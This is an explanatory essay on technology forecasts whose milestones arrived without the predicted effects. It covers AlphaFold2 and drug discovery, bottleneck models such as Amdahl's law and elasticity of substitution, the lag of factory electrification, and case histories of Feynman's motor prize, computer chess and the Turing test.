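# Forecast milestones that were reached without their predicted consequences

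## What counts as a milestone reached without its consequence

People who forecast technology often name a technical achievement and assume that large effects will follow it. For example, they might predict that new medicines will come faster once a computer can predict the shapes of proteins, or that research will speed up once AI can write software. Many current predictions about AI have this form. Sometimes the effects follow the achievement roughly as expected, but in other cases they come years late, turn out weaker, appear in a different field or have not come at all.

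AlphaFold2, an AI system from the London company DeepMind, is a recent and well-documented example. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to the economists Hill and Stein in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). On 30 November 2020 the organisers of CASP, a biennial test of methods for predicting protein structure, announced that AlphaFold2 had matched laboratory accuracy on about two-thirds of that year's proteins. Their press release was titled *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research*. In Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, Andrei Lupas, an evolutionary biologist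 who assessed the entries, predicted that AlphaFold would change medicine, research, bioengineering and "everything".

### The three parts of a forecast

Lupas's remark combines three things. The *milestone* is a technical achievement named in advance, with a test for whether it has been reached. In this case, it was predicting a single protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence about as accurately as an experiment would. The *downstream consequence* is the effect on science, the economy or society that the forecaster expects to follow, such as a change in medicine. The *linking assumption* is the claim that reaching the milestone will bring about the consequence, and forecasters often leave it unstated.

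For medicine, the linking assumption has several parts. A protein's structure has to reveal something about what the protein does. That knowledge has to help chemists find a molecule that binds to the protein and alters its behaviour, and the molecule then has to prove safe and effective in animals and in people. The assumption also requires that drug developers were short of structures to begin with. Chemistry World's *Predicting protein structure doesn’t necessarily say much about function* recalls a widespread belief that structure prediction would be "of immense value to the life sciences" and, as its title indicates, casts doubt on the step from structure to function.

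A person can accept that a milestone was reached and still reject its link to the predicted consequence. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had worked on protein structure prediction for a decade, agreed that DeepMind had solved the problem for single protein chains. But he thought the short-term answer to whether this would change drug discovery was "most likely no". Most of the cost of a drug lies in the later stages of development, which faster structure prediction doesn't change. He also saw a mismatch in the early stages, because AlphaFold2 predicted the shape of a protein on its own, whereas chemists mostly need its shape with a drug molecule attached, often to within less than an ångström (a tenth of a nanometre).

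### The test for a case

A case has to meet four conditions before anyone can call it a milestone reached without its consequence:

- Someone stated beforehand that the milestone would lead to the consequence.
- There is evidence that developers reached the milestone.
- The consequence is something an outsider can observe, such as a number of approved drugs.
- The forecaster gave a date by which the consequence was due, or wording from which a reader can work one out.

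On the evidence for the milestone, AlphaFold2 does well. CASP's main score, GDT-TS, starts by laying the predicted structure over the experimental one. Assessors then work out what percentage of the amino acids sit within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions, and take the average of the four percentages:

GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A model with 70% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 90% within 2 and all within 4 would score 90. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) reported a median score of 92.4 for AlphaFold2. The pass mark is debatable. CASP's chair, John Moult, informally treated 90 as the level of experimental results, while Lupas, Pereira and colleagues put it at 95 in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). At least half of AlphaFold2's predictions scored below 95.

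A check from outside the scoring system is more persuasive. One assessor remarked that the group behind the predictions, then anonymous, was either close to solving the problem or had somehow cheated. Lupas's laboratory had failed for almost ten years to turn its X-ray data on a protein from a heat-loving microbe into a structure, so nobody could have looked up the answer. With AlphaFold2's model, the team solved the structure in half an hour.

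The milestone was also narrow. Lupas and colleagues wrote that DeepMind had solved the folding problem for most single proteins, in the basic sense of deducing a static shape from a sequence. AlphaFold2's scope did not include how a protein folds, changes shape or recognises its partners.

Lupas's prediction, however, fails the test. He made it before the effects and the milestone was real, but "change medicine" has no measure and no date. An enthusiast could call it fulfilled because AlphaFold had helped one laboratory, and a sceptic could still deny it after a dozen new drugs. In June 2024 the structural biologist Paul Adams said in Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* that AlphaFold "changed everything and nothing", and no count would settle whether he or Lupas was right. Sceptical forecasts can have the same defect. Chemistry World's *Why AlphaFold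 won't revolutionise drug discovery* makes a prediction in its title without setting a deadline or defining a revolution.

Other statements from the time come closer. BioCentury's *What DeepMind’s leap means for structure-based drug developers* (2021) forecast that AlphaFold would open more drug targets to structure-based methods, more quickly. Anyone with the right database could count those targets, but BioCentury gave no date. DeepMind wrote only that its predictions "could" enable more precise work on drug development, which is hard to prove wrong.

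Some cases don't qualify because the expectation appears only in hindsight. In *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?*, McDonough (2024) reported Harvard researcher Nazim Bouatta's view that treatments for disease had not advanced as much "as some might have anticipated", but the quote doesn't specify who expected more progress or how much. Positive assessments can have the same problem. Five years after DeepMind's 2020 announcement, the company's John Jumper told Fortune (2025) that the impact had "exceeded all of our expectations", but the announcement contained no figure to compare the impact with.

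A predicted consequence may also not be due yet. AlQuraishi expected systems like AlphaFold to begin undercutting X-ray crystallography, the main experimental method, only after three to five years. Hill and Stein found almost no fall in the number of experimental structures, but their count stops in March 2024, little more than three years after the announcement, which is too early to fairly judge his forecast wrong.

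### Five outcomes

A case that passes the test has one of five outcomes. The examples in the table all use an invented forecast dated December 2020: if AI predicts single-protein structures to laboratory accuracy, drug researchers will be testing compounds against twice as many proteins by the end of 2025.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| On time | The consequence arrives by the date, at roughly the predicted size | The number of proteins under test doubles by December 2025 |
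| Late | The consequence arrives at roughly the predicted size, but after the date | The number doubles in 2029 |
| Smaller | An effect of the predicted kind arrives, but well short of the predicted size | The number rises by a tenth |
| Displaced | Little changes where the forecaster looked, and the effect appears somewhere else | Drug testing stays flat while basic research on newly modelled proteins grows |
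| Absent so far | The date has passed and nobody has found the effect, there or elsewhere | Drug testing and basic research both stay flat |

The displacement example is close to what Hill and Stein found. The categories can overlap, since an effect may be both late and small. An effect classed as "smaller" may need to be reclassified if it keeps growing.

The hardest categories to tell apart are "late" and "absent so far". The *lag* is the time between the milestone and the consequence, and nobody knows its length until the consequence arrives. If five years pass with no effect, an observer knows only that the lag is longer than five years. The effect might arrive in year eight or never. The label "absent so far" therefore depends as much on when the observer checks as on the technology.

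Waiting does provide some evidence, and a little probability theory indicates how much. Let *p* be the initial probability that the consequence will ever come. Let *F* be the probability that, if it is coming at all, it will have come by now. After a period with no effect, the probability that it is still on its way is

p(1 − F) / [p(1 − F) + (1 − p)]

Suppose *p* is 80%. If only 5% of such effects would have shown up by now, their absence lowers *p* to 79%. If 90% would have shown up, their absence lowers it to 29%. How much the absence matters therefore depends on how long effects of that kind normally take.

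Medicines typically take 10 to 15 years to develop, according to Hill and Stein. Regulators approved saquinavir, an early HIV drug, six years after researchers published the structure of the protein it blocks, but they did so under emergency rules that shortened the usual process. DeepMind released AlphaFold2's code and its first 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021. At the typical pace, a drug project that began then with one of those structures would finish between 2031 and 2036, so the lack of such a drug in 2026 is very weak evidence against the forecast.

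The starting date also matters. An effect due "within five years of AlphaFold2" was due in November 2025 counting from the announcement, or in July 2026 counting from the release. It is not due until July 2027 counting from when DeepMind published predictions for nearly all catalogued proteins.

### Two explanations for a missing consequence

When a case passes the test but the consequence is late, small, displaced or absent, there are two broad explanations, which have different implications for the next forecast.

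The milestone may have been a poor *proxy*, meaning that the task or score people measured did not stand for the broader ability they cared about. This happened in protein structure prediction in the early 1990s. Lupas and colleagues describe a period of excitement when researchers reported rapid and often decisive advances, but practical applications did not keep up. Some of the successes may have been "postdiction", in which researchers predicted structures they already knew. Moult and others set up CASP in 1994 to rule this out by using unpublished structures, and in the first round the predictions for the hardest proteins were essentially random. The applications were missing because researchers had never had the broader ability.

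Alternatively, the ability may have been real, but other steps limited its effect. A *bottleneck* is the step that limits the speed or output of a whole process, whatever happens to the other steps. AlQuraishi makes a bottleneck argument about the later stages of drug development. A technology may also lack *complementary inputs*, the other things it needs to have its effect, such as data, equipment, skills, rules or reorganised work.

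A forecaster can tell these explanations apart by looking at the step the milestone was supposed to improve. If the milestone was a poor proxy, people who use the new tool for real work will gain little even at that step. If there is a bottleneck later in the process, they will gain a lot at that step, but total output will barely change and unfinished work may pile up before the bottleneck. A better test would help if the proxy was poor, but if there is a bottleneck, the forecaster needs to study the rest of the process, because further progress on the same ability will do little.

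Poor proxies and bottlenecks are not always easy to tell apart. AlphaFold2 could not predict how a protein binds to a drug molecule, which makes the CASP score a poor proxy if binding is part of "knowing the structure", or makes binding a bottleneck if it is a separate task. The most workable rule is to check which ability the forecaster named. Both explanations can also hold in a single case.

### What each kind of evidence can show

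No single method covers the whole path from milestone to consequence. Economists model research or production as a set of connected steps and calculate how much faster the whole process can go when one step becomes cheap. These models show under what assumptions a huge advance in one step has only a small overall effect, but they do not identify the slow step in any real industry.

Case histories can cover decades, which is often the only way to tell a late consequence from one that never came. They can also draw on articles and interviews from the time to establish what people expected. But they can't show what would have happened without the milestone. Writers also tend to choose striking cases, so a collection of case histories is poor evidence of how often predicted consequences fail to follow.

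A *natural experiment* gives better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers compare cases that an outside event affected with cases it didn't, without assigning the groups at random. Only 8% of the proteins in the database that Hill and Stein studied had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2. Its release in 2021 added a lot of information about the other 92%, so the two economists could compare research on the two groups before and after. Because this method measures only the difference between the groups, it would miss any increase in research that was equal across all proteins. It would also miss the many drug experiments that companies never publish.

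Records of drug pipelines and employment count the things forecasters usually talk about, such as medicines approved, projects abandoned and people in work. They can also show the stage at which projects stall. But prices, laws and demand change over the same years, and a total cannot separate their effects from those of the technology.

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly choose who gets to use a tool and then measure the results. This is the most direct way to check whether an ability shown on a benchmark helps with real work, and therefore whether the milestone was a poor proxy. But most trials are short and cover a single task. A programmer who finishes a task sooner may still wait a week for a colleague's review, and a trial that ends with the task will not record that delay.

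Surveys and scorecards of past forecasts provide a dated record of what people expected before they knew the result, which the other methods mostly lack. Few cases could pass the test without such a record. But surveys measure belief, and respondents who agree that "AI will transform medicine" may have quite different transformations in mind.

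## Theory: why solving one step can leave the whole process slow

The best-known model of a bottleneck comes from computer design. Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, argued that linking processors together to share a job would speed up computers only to a limited extent (Amdahl 1967). Many engineers in the 1960s expected the next big advances to come from this approach. But about 40% of the instructions that computers ran were "housekeeping" to manage data, and these apparently had to run one after another, so extra processors could not share them. Amdahl thought that designers might halve this overhead but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. The computer would therefore run at most five to seven times as fast, however many processors they added. Later engineers turned his argument into a formula known as Amdahl's law.

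### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a share *p* of that time goes on a step that a new tool makes *s* times faster. The other steps still take 1 − p. The improved step now takes p/s, so the whole job takes (1 − p) + p/s. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a tool makes 20% of a job ten times faster, the job takes 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 of its old time, and the speed-up is 1/0.82, or about 1.22. Making the tool infinitely fast would raise the speed-up only to 1.25, because the other 80% of the job still takes as long as before. If a tool makes 30% of a job instantaneous, the job takes 0.7 of its old time, and the speed-up is 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

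| Share of the job improved | Speed-up if that share becomes ten times faster | Speed-up if it becomes instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

A graph of the last column would stay almost flat for most of its length and then rise sharply. Eliminating the first half of a job doubles its speed, and so does raising the share eliminated from 98% to 99%. As a technology takes over one step after another, overall speed therefore changes little for a long time, and most of the gain comes with the last few steps.

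The law can also show what a forecast requires. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 (quoted in Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026, *AI in Science*). On Amdahl's assumptions, this tenfold speed-up is possible only if the steps that AI can't accelerate take up at most a tenth of the time today, even if every other step became instantaneous. If growing cells, recruiting patients and waiting for results take up more than that, and AI can't accelerate them, then either the forecast is wrong or the assumptions don't apply.

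### Processes that depend on their weakest step

Amdahl's law is about time, but economists have built related models of quality and output. Michael Kremer named his after the O-rings, the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle had thousands of components, and one faulty kind was enough. In the model that Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, proposed, each task has a quality *q*, the share of the product's full value that survives the task on average. Leaving aside capital and the scale of production, output depends on all the qualities multiplied together:

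output ∝ q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

With ten tasks at 95% quality each, the product keeps about 60% of its full value. Perfecting one task raises that to only 63%, while bringing all ten to 99% raises it to 90%. Kremer also assumed that quantity cannot make up for quality, so a restaurant cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

The value of improving one step therefore depends on how reliable the other steps are. Perfecting the tenth task adds about 3 percentage points to overall reliability when the other nine are each 95% reliable, but 4.6 points when they are each 99% reliable. A milestone can thus have a small effect when developers reach it and a larger one years later, even if the technology itself hasn't changed.

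Multiplication creates a fairly mild bottleneck, though. Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages (generating questions, ideas and designs, and then testing) and write scientific productivity as the product of the four. A weak stage lowers the total but doesn't cap it, because a tenfold gain at the design stage still gives a tenfold gain overall. Kremer's model has a ceiling only because no task can be done better than perfectly. The overall gain from a huge advance in one step depends on how far strength in one step can make up for weakness in others.

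### How far one input can replace another

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, points out that an ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that someone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have expected most workers to become obsolete. But the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

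Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, to describe what limits such gains. It measures how readily producers switch between inputs when relative prices change. If σ is 0.5 and one input becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, producers use about 5% more of it relative to the other. If σ is above 1, they switch so readily that they spend a larger share of their budget on the cheaper input, and if it is below 1, they spend a smaller share.

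The standard formula for two equally important inputs, X₁ and X₂, is

output = [(X₁ʳ + X₂ʳ) / 2]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1, and then one rises to 100 while the other stays the same.

| σ | How the inputs combine | Output when one input reaches 100 | Output if that input becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The scarcer input sets output | 1 | 1 |
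| 0.3 | Weak substitution | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | Harmonic mean, as in Amdahl's law | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | Geometric mean, a form of multiplication | 10 | No limit |
| Infinite | Perfect substitutes | 50.5 | No limit |

The same hundredfold advance can leave output unchanged or raise it fiftyfold, depending only on σ. Forecasters who expect a huge advance in one ability to transform a whole field are implicitly assuming that σ is at least 1.

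Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this logic to the whole US economy. They call tasks "weak links" when σ is below 1, because output can't exceed what the scarcest task allows. If a set of tasks accounts for a share S of all spending and machines become infinitely productive at them, while the output of every other task stays the same, total output rises by a factor of

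(1 / (1 − S))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. Infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less than 1% at the economists' preferred value of 0.3. They also consider AI that is infinitely productive at all work a person could do at a computer, which they estimate is a third of GDP. GDP would then rise by a little under a fifth at σ = 0.3, rise by half at σ = 0.5 and more than triple at σ = 0.75, while at σ = 1 the gain would have no limit.

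Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, applies the same kind of model to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). About two-thirds of research spending goes on people, so he starts with machines and other non-labour inputs at one-third of spending. With σ at 0.5, making all of these inputs infinitely productive multiplies the rate of progress by 2.25, compared with 1.5 under Amdahl's law. Jones's figure is higher because he lets the laboratory move its money. Once the machine tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can spend that third of its budget on the remaining tasks and do 1.5 times as much of each, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, because the rest need microscopes, buildings or particle accelerators, the limit falls to 1.44.

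The limit on acceleration rises sharply when AI also takes over work that people do now. If infinitely capable AI did all the machine tasks and a quarter of researchers' current tasks, progress could become at most 4 times faster. If it did 90% of researchers' tasks, the limit would be 225 times. Under these assumptions, a tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of human research tasks, however good it is at the ones it already does. Jones expects the limits to vary by field. Very capable AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but might do so only modestly in drug development or particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work.

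He also describes a "double bottleneck". Even if research on solar cells became ten times faster, the economy would still depend on fields where progress stayed slow. So a forecast about economic growth has to account for two sets of weak links, one within each research process and another between industries.

These results depend heavily on σ, and several kinds of evidence put it below 1. Jones cites a 2019 study he wrote with Ahmadpoor, which estimated the equivalent number for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It found bottlenecks in all of them, with a median close to σ = 0.5. However, the study varied the people in research teams, not the machines. Jones and Tonetti rely partly on estimates for capital and labour in general, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as an upper limit for substitution between tasks.

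Their most direct evidence concerns computers. The number of transistors on a chip has grown by a factor of about 50 million since the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to computers rose only to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If businesses could easily have replaced other inputs with computing, that share should have risen as computing became cheaper. This is good evidence about the computers of the past 25 years, but it does not measure how easily newer AI can replace other inputs.

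### Why factories took 40 years to benefit from electricity

The models so far show how much a process can gain, but not how long the gain takes. The standard history of such a delay is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David. Economists were then puzzled that computers had spread through offices without much effect on productivity statistics. David replied that electricity would have puzzled an observer in 1900 just as much.

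A working light bulb existed by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But by the turn of the century only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Devine (1983) found that steam engines still supplied about 80% of that power. Electricity overtook steam by 1920 and reached 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that American manufacturing productivity growth accelerated markedly after the First World War.

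David's explanation was that factories had to change almost everything around the motor. According to History News Network, a steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove a whole production line through belts, all at the same speed. Owners stacked the floors around the engine to keep the machines close to it. An owner who only replaced the engine with a large electric motor kept the belts, the building and the old flow of work, and gained little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, so that managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and run only the ones they needed. That required new buildings, new designs and workers with different skills. Owners whose steam plant still worked also had little reason to scrap it.

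In this account the milestone was real and its effect was eventually large, but the complementary inputs took decades to build. The history is weaker evidence of how much of the 1920s surge came from electricity. BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* notes that mains power became cheaper and more reliable in the same period, while new limits on immigration pushed up wages and gave owners a stronger reason to reorganise. These changes could also have raised productivity in other ways. David's figures don't include a dated forecast from the 1880s, so they show how long a lag can last but not that anyone's prediction failed. Some sceptics have argued that computers and electrification spread too differently to compare, but David rejects this in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* and offers further evidence for the parallel.

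### The productivity J-curve

Part of a delay may also come from how statisticians measure productivity. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson note that firms have to invest in a new general-purpose technology before they benefit from it. Much of this investment is intangible, such as training staff, redesigning procedures and building databases. National accounts count the workers who do this work but largely omit what they produce.

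Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It assigns 10 of them to reorganise the firm around a new technology, and output falls to 90 units. Official figures show a 10% fall in productivity, although the firm is also building something valuable. Some years later the reorganisation is complete, and the same 100 workers make 120 units. The figures now show a sudden rise, with none of it credited to the earlier investment. On a graph, measured productivity first dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. In the journal version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) conclude that official figures understate productivity growth in a technology's early years and overstate it later.

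The three economists estimated the size of this error for computer hardware, software and research spending in the United States. They measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to combined labour and capital. Once they included the missing investment, productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. They found the strongest effect in software. For AI, the effects were small but growing when they first published in 2018.

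The J-curve is a reason not to treat flat productivity as proof that a technology has failed. But forecasters can also use it to explain away real failures, so they should check whether firms are making the necessary investment, such as retraining staff or changing how they work. If firms are not, there is little reason to expect a later surge in productivity.

### A ceiling, a delay or a moving bottleneck

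The models lead to three different expectations about what happens after a milestone.

| Model | Expected path | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares of work (Amdahl) | An early gain, then a permanent ceiling | Further improvements to the same step barely change the total |
| Complementary investment (David; the J-curve) | A long delay, then a surge | Firms spend heavily on reorganisation while measured productivity stays flat, and those that finish first pull ahead |
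| Successive weak links (Jones and Tonetti) | Gains in stages as the bottleneck moves | After each advance, time and money pile up at a different step |

These paths matter for judging a forecast whose date has passed. Under a permanent ceiling, a small effect will stay small however long we wait. If the effect depends on complementary investment, twenty years with little effect may be normal, as it was for factory electricity. If the bottleneck moves, the outcome depends on whether anyone can improve the next slow step.

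AlphaFold may be an example of a moving bottleneck. Hill and Stein think the lack of structures had been holding back basic research on many proteins, and that drug developers now need more of that research before they can use the new structures.

Jones and Tonetti argue that long-run growth has mostly depended on fixing one weak link after another. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving at their actual rate, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. The tasks that people still did by hand would have limited the gains from better machines. The figure is fragile because they relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks were automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of how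 much faster machines improved than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

In their simulations of the future, long-run growth depends heavily on whether the last few tasks can be automated. If 5% of tasks can never be automated, then at σ = 0.3 infinite productivity in the other 95% raises output only about 3.6 times, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the rest. If machines can take over every task, growth accelerates without limit. In both cases, when the model continues the patterns of American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their previous trend. Decades of data might therefore not be enough to tell whether an economy's growth will eventually slow or keep accelerating.

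Weak links may also slow a technology's benefits more than its harms, so one that raises output slowly could still do damage quickly. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a chain's builder has to strengthen nearly every link, whereas an attacker has to break only one.

### Objections to the models

The oldest objection to Amdahl's law is that the shares of work are not fixed. John Gustafson and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three practical problems on a computer with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence, so Amdahl's law gave a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200 times. But *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times.

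The explanation is that scientists with a bigger computer usually run a bigger problem. They make a simulation more detailed and keep the running time about the same. The part that processors can share grows with the problem, while the sequential part hardly grows. If s′ and p′ are the shares of time that the parallel computer spends on sequential and shared work, and N is the number of processors, then

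scaled speed-up = s′ + p′N

The formula rises in a straight line as processors are added and has no ceiling.

Both calculations are correct. Gustafson measured how much more work a computer can do in a fixed time, while Amdahl's law gives how much sooner it can finish a fixed piece of work. Gustafson's formula therefore fits a forecast that scientists will run far larger simulations. But a forecast that a particular medicine will reach patients in half the time concerns a fixed job, and the slow steps in that job still limit how much time can be saved.

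A related objection is that people use a step far more once it becomes cheap. If AI can write code for almost nothing, for example, researchers may run many analyses that they would never have paid for. This can raise output in ways that a calculation based on old habits would miss. But heavier use doesn't remove a bottleneck by itself. People use vastly more computing than in 2000, yet computers earn a smaller share of income, which suggests that each addition to computing was worth less than the last. The bottleneck eases only if the cheap step can partly replace the slow one, for instance if better simulations let a laboratory skip some experiments. In the models that would mean a higher σ, so the dispute is partly about how large σ is.

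Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a different criticism of Jones and Tonetti. In their model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but in practice companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. Amdahl anticipated this point. He admitted that engineers had overcome one obstacle after another, but added that a bottleneck that was easy to remove would already be gone. The later history of computer chips partly supports both sides. In the mid-2000s, manufacturers could no longer make single processors much faster, so they put several on each chip, which Amdahl had hoped to avoid. Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, found that progress continued but soon met another limit, because each additional active transistor now used more power. A MacBook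 Pro had two processors in 2006 and only four in 2017.

Coey also questions the assumption that a person or a machine does each task alone. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a better computer doesn't speed up a task that a worker still does by hand. But a doctor or engineer may use AI within the slow step and finish it faster, which would raise the ceiling. On the other hand, new tools can create new work for people, as Benjamin Jones notes, and someone may have to check the machine's output. The models leave out both effects, and the balance between them probably differs by field.

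The remaining disagreement is about whether past figures will still apply. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, and growth reaches nearly 10% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects at least 30% by then, mainly because it predicts earlier automation. Coey suggests that AI might act as a digital workforce or speed up its own improvement, which would relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model. He concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than modelling them.

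## Case histories: a tiny motor, chess, the Turing test and famous theorems

The models in the previous section assume that a milestone reflects a real ability and describe what limits its effects. But people value some achievements mainly as signs of something larger, and such signs can mislead. All four milestones below were valued in this way.

| Milestone | When forecasters expected it | When it came | What people thought it would bring or show |
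|---|---|---|---|
| An electric motor in a 1/64-inch cube | Soon after 1959 | 1960 | New ways of making small things |
| A computer that beats the world chess champion | By 1967 | 1997 | An understanding of human thought, or general intelligence |
| A pass in the Turing test | About 2000 | 2025 | General acceptance that machines think |
| An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis | About 2050, in one recent guess | 2026 | New mathematics and, for some, dangerously capable AI |

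### Feynman's motor

In December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a lecture called *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, about building and controlling things on a very small scale. He offered $1,000 to the first person to make a working electric motor that fitted inside a cube 1/64 of an inch (0.4 millimetres) wide, and another $1,000 for shrinking a page of a book to 1/25,000 scale, still readable with an electron microscope. He expected both prizes to be won soon.

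Feynman hoped that building the motor would lead to new methods of manufacture. In the lecture, he suggested mechanical hands that would build smaller hands, which would build still smaller ones. But William McLellan, a Californian engineer, won the prize within a year using existing methods. He worked by hand under a microscope, with tools that included a watchmaker's lathe and a sharpened toothpick. Feynman paid him the prize because the motor met every condition.

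The size limit made the motor a poor test for new techniques, because a very patient craftsman could just about work at 0.4 millimetres using old ones. The book page was a better test of this. Nobody won that prize until 1985, when Tom Newman, a Stanford graduate student, wrote the first page of *A Tale of Two Cities* with an electron beam. But the prize had not produced the technique, which chip makers had already developed for their own purposes.

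Manufacturing on a tiny scale did arrive, but by other routes. Chip makers kept shrinking their circuits, and in 1981 two IBM researchers invented the scanning tunnelling microscope, which later let scientists move single atoms. The anthropologist Chris Toumey reported in *Apostolic Succession* (2005) that the inventors had not known of Feynman's lecture. Feynman set no date for the new methods, so his hope was not strictly a failed forecast. The motor is still a clear example of a poor proxy, since it revealed almost nothing about the state of manufacturing.

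### Chess

In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon and Newell had predicted in a speech in November 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

It seemed reasonable to link chess to human thought because the game is so large. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking *d* moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means considering about 35ᵈ positions, or more than two trillion at eight moves. It therefore seemed that a strong program would have to pick out the few moves worth considering, as people do. Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), speculating that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have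 "general intelligence" and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, by 3½ games to 2½. It did so mainly by searching through an enormous number of positions:

1. It generated its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on.
2. It scored the positions at the end of each line with a formula that combined about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king.
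3. It worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each side would always choose its best move.

A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning made this practical. Once the program has found one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative, it can ignore the other replies to that move. In the best case, this cuts the number of positions from 35^d to about 35^(d/2), which doubles the depth a computer can reach in the same time. Deep Blue's 480 custom chips could examine up to 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. That is enough to look almost 7 moves ahead without pruning and almost 14 with perfect pruning. *Deep Blue* (2002), by the machine's designers Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, reports that the machine looked about 12 moves ahead in practice, and much further where one side had few good options. The machine also had a library of openings that grandmasters helped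 prepare.

Simon and Newell were therefore right that a computer would become champion, but their date was 30 years too early. The larger consequence did not follow, because Deep Blue could only play chess. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, when an earlier version of the machine won a single game against Kasparov. He told the New York Times that a player could bypass deep thinking, much as you can fly "without flapping your wings".

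This was partly because programmers had aimed at winning. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. A more general method succeeded in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same learning procedure to teach itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But a program could become champion without such a method, so a win at chess was weak evidence that anyone had found one.

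A person might also have expected machines to kill off human chess. *Math after AI* (2026) remarks that the game is "actually thriving".

### The Turing test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that an interrogator should exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questions. He also expected that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

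Later forecasters attached more significance to passing the Turing test. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who bet in 2002 that a machine would pass by 2029, regarded passing as a sign of human-level intelligence. The terms of his bet are much stricter than Turing's, since each judge must question each candidate for two hours.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025) reported the first convincing pass in the original format. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator held two text conversations at once for up to five minutes, one with a person and one with an AI system, and then decided which was human. They analyzed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages. Two of the AI models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1, played some games with a short instruction to appear human and others with a detailed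 persona of a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check whether interrogators were paying attention.
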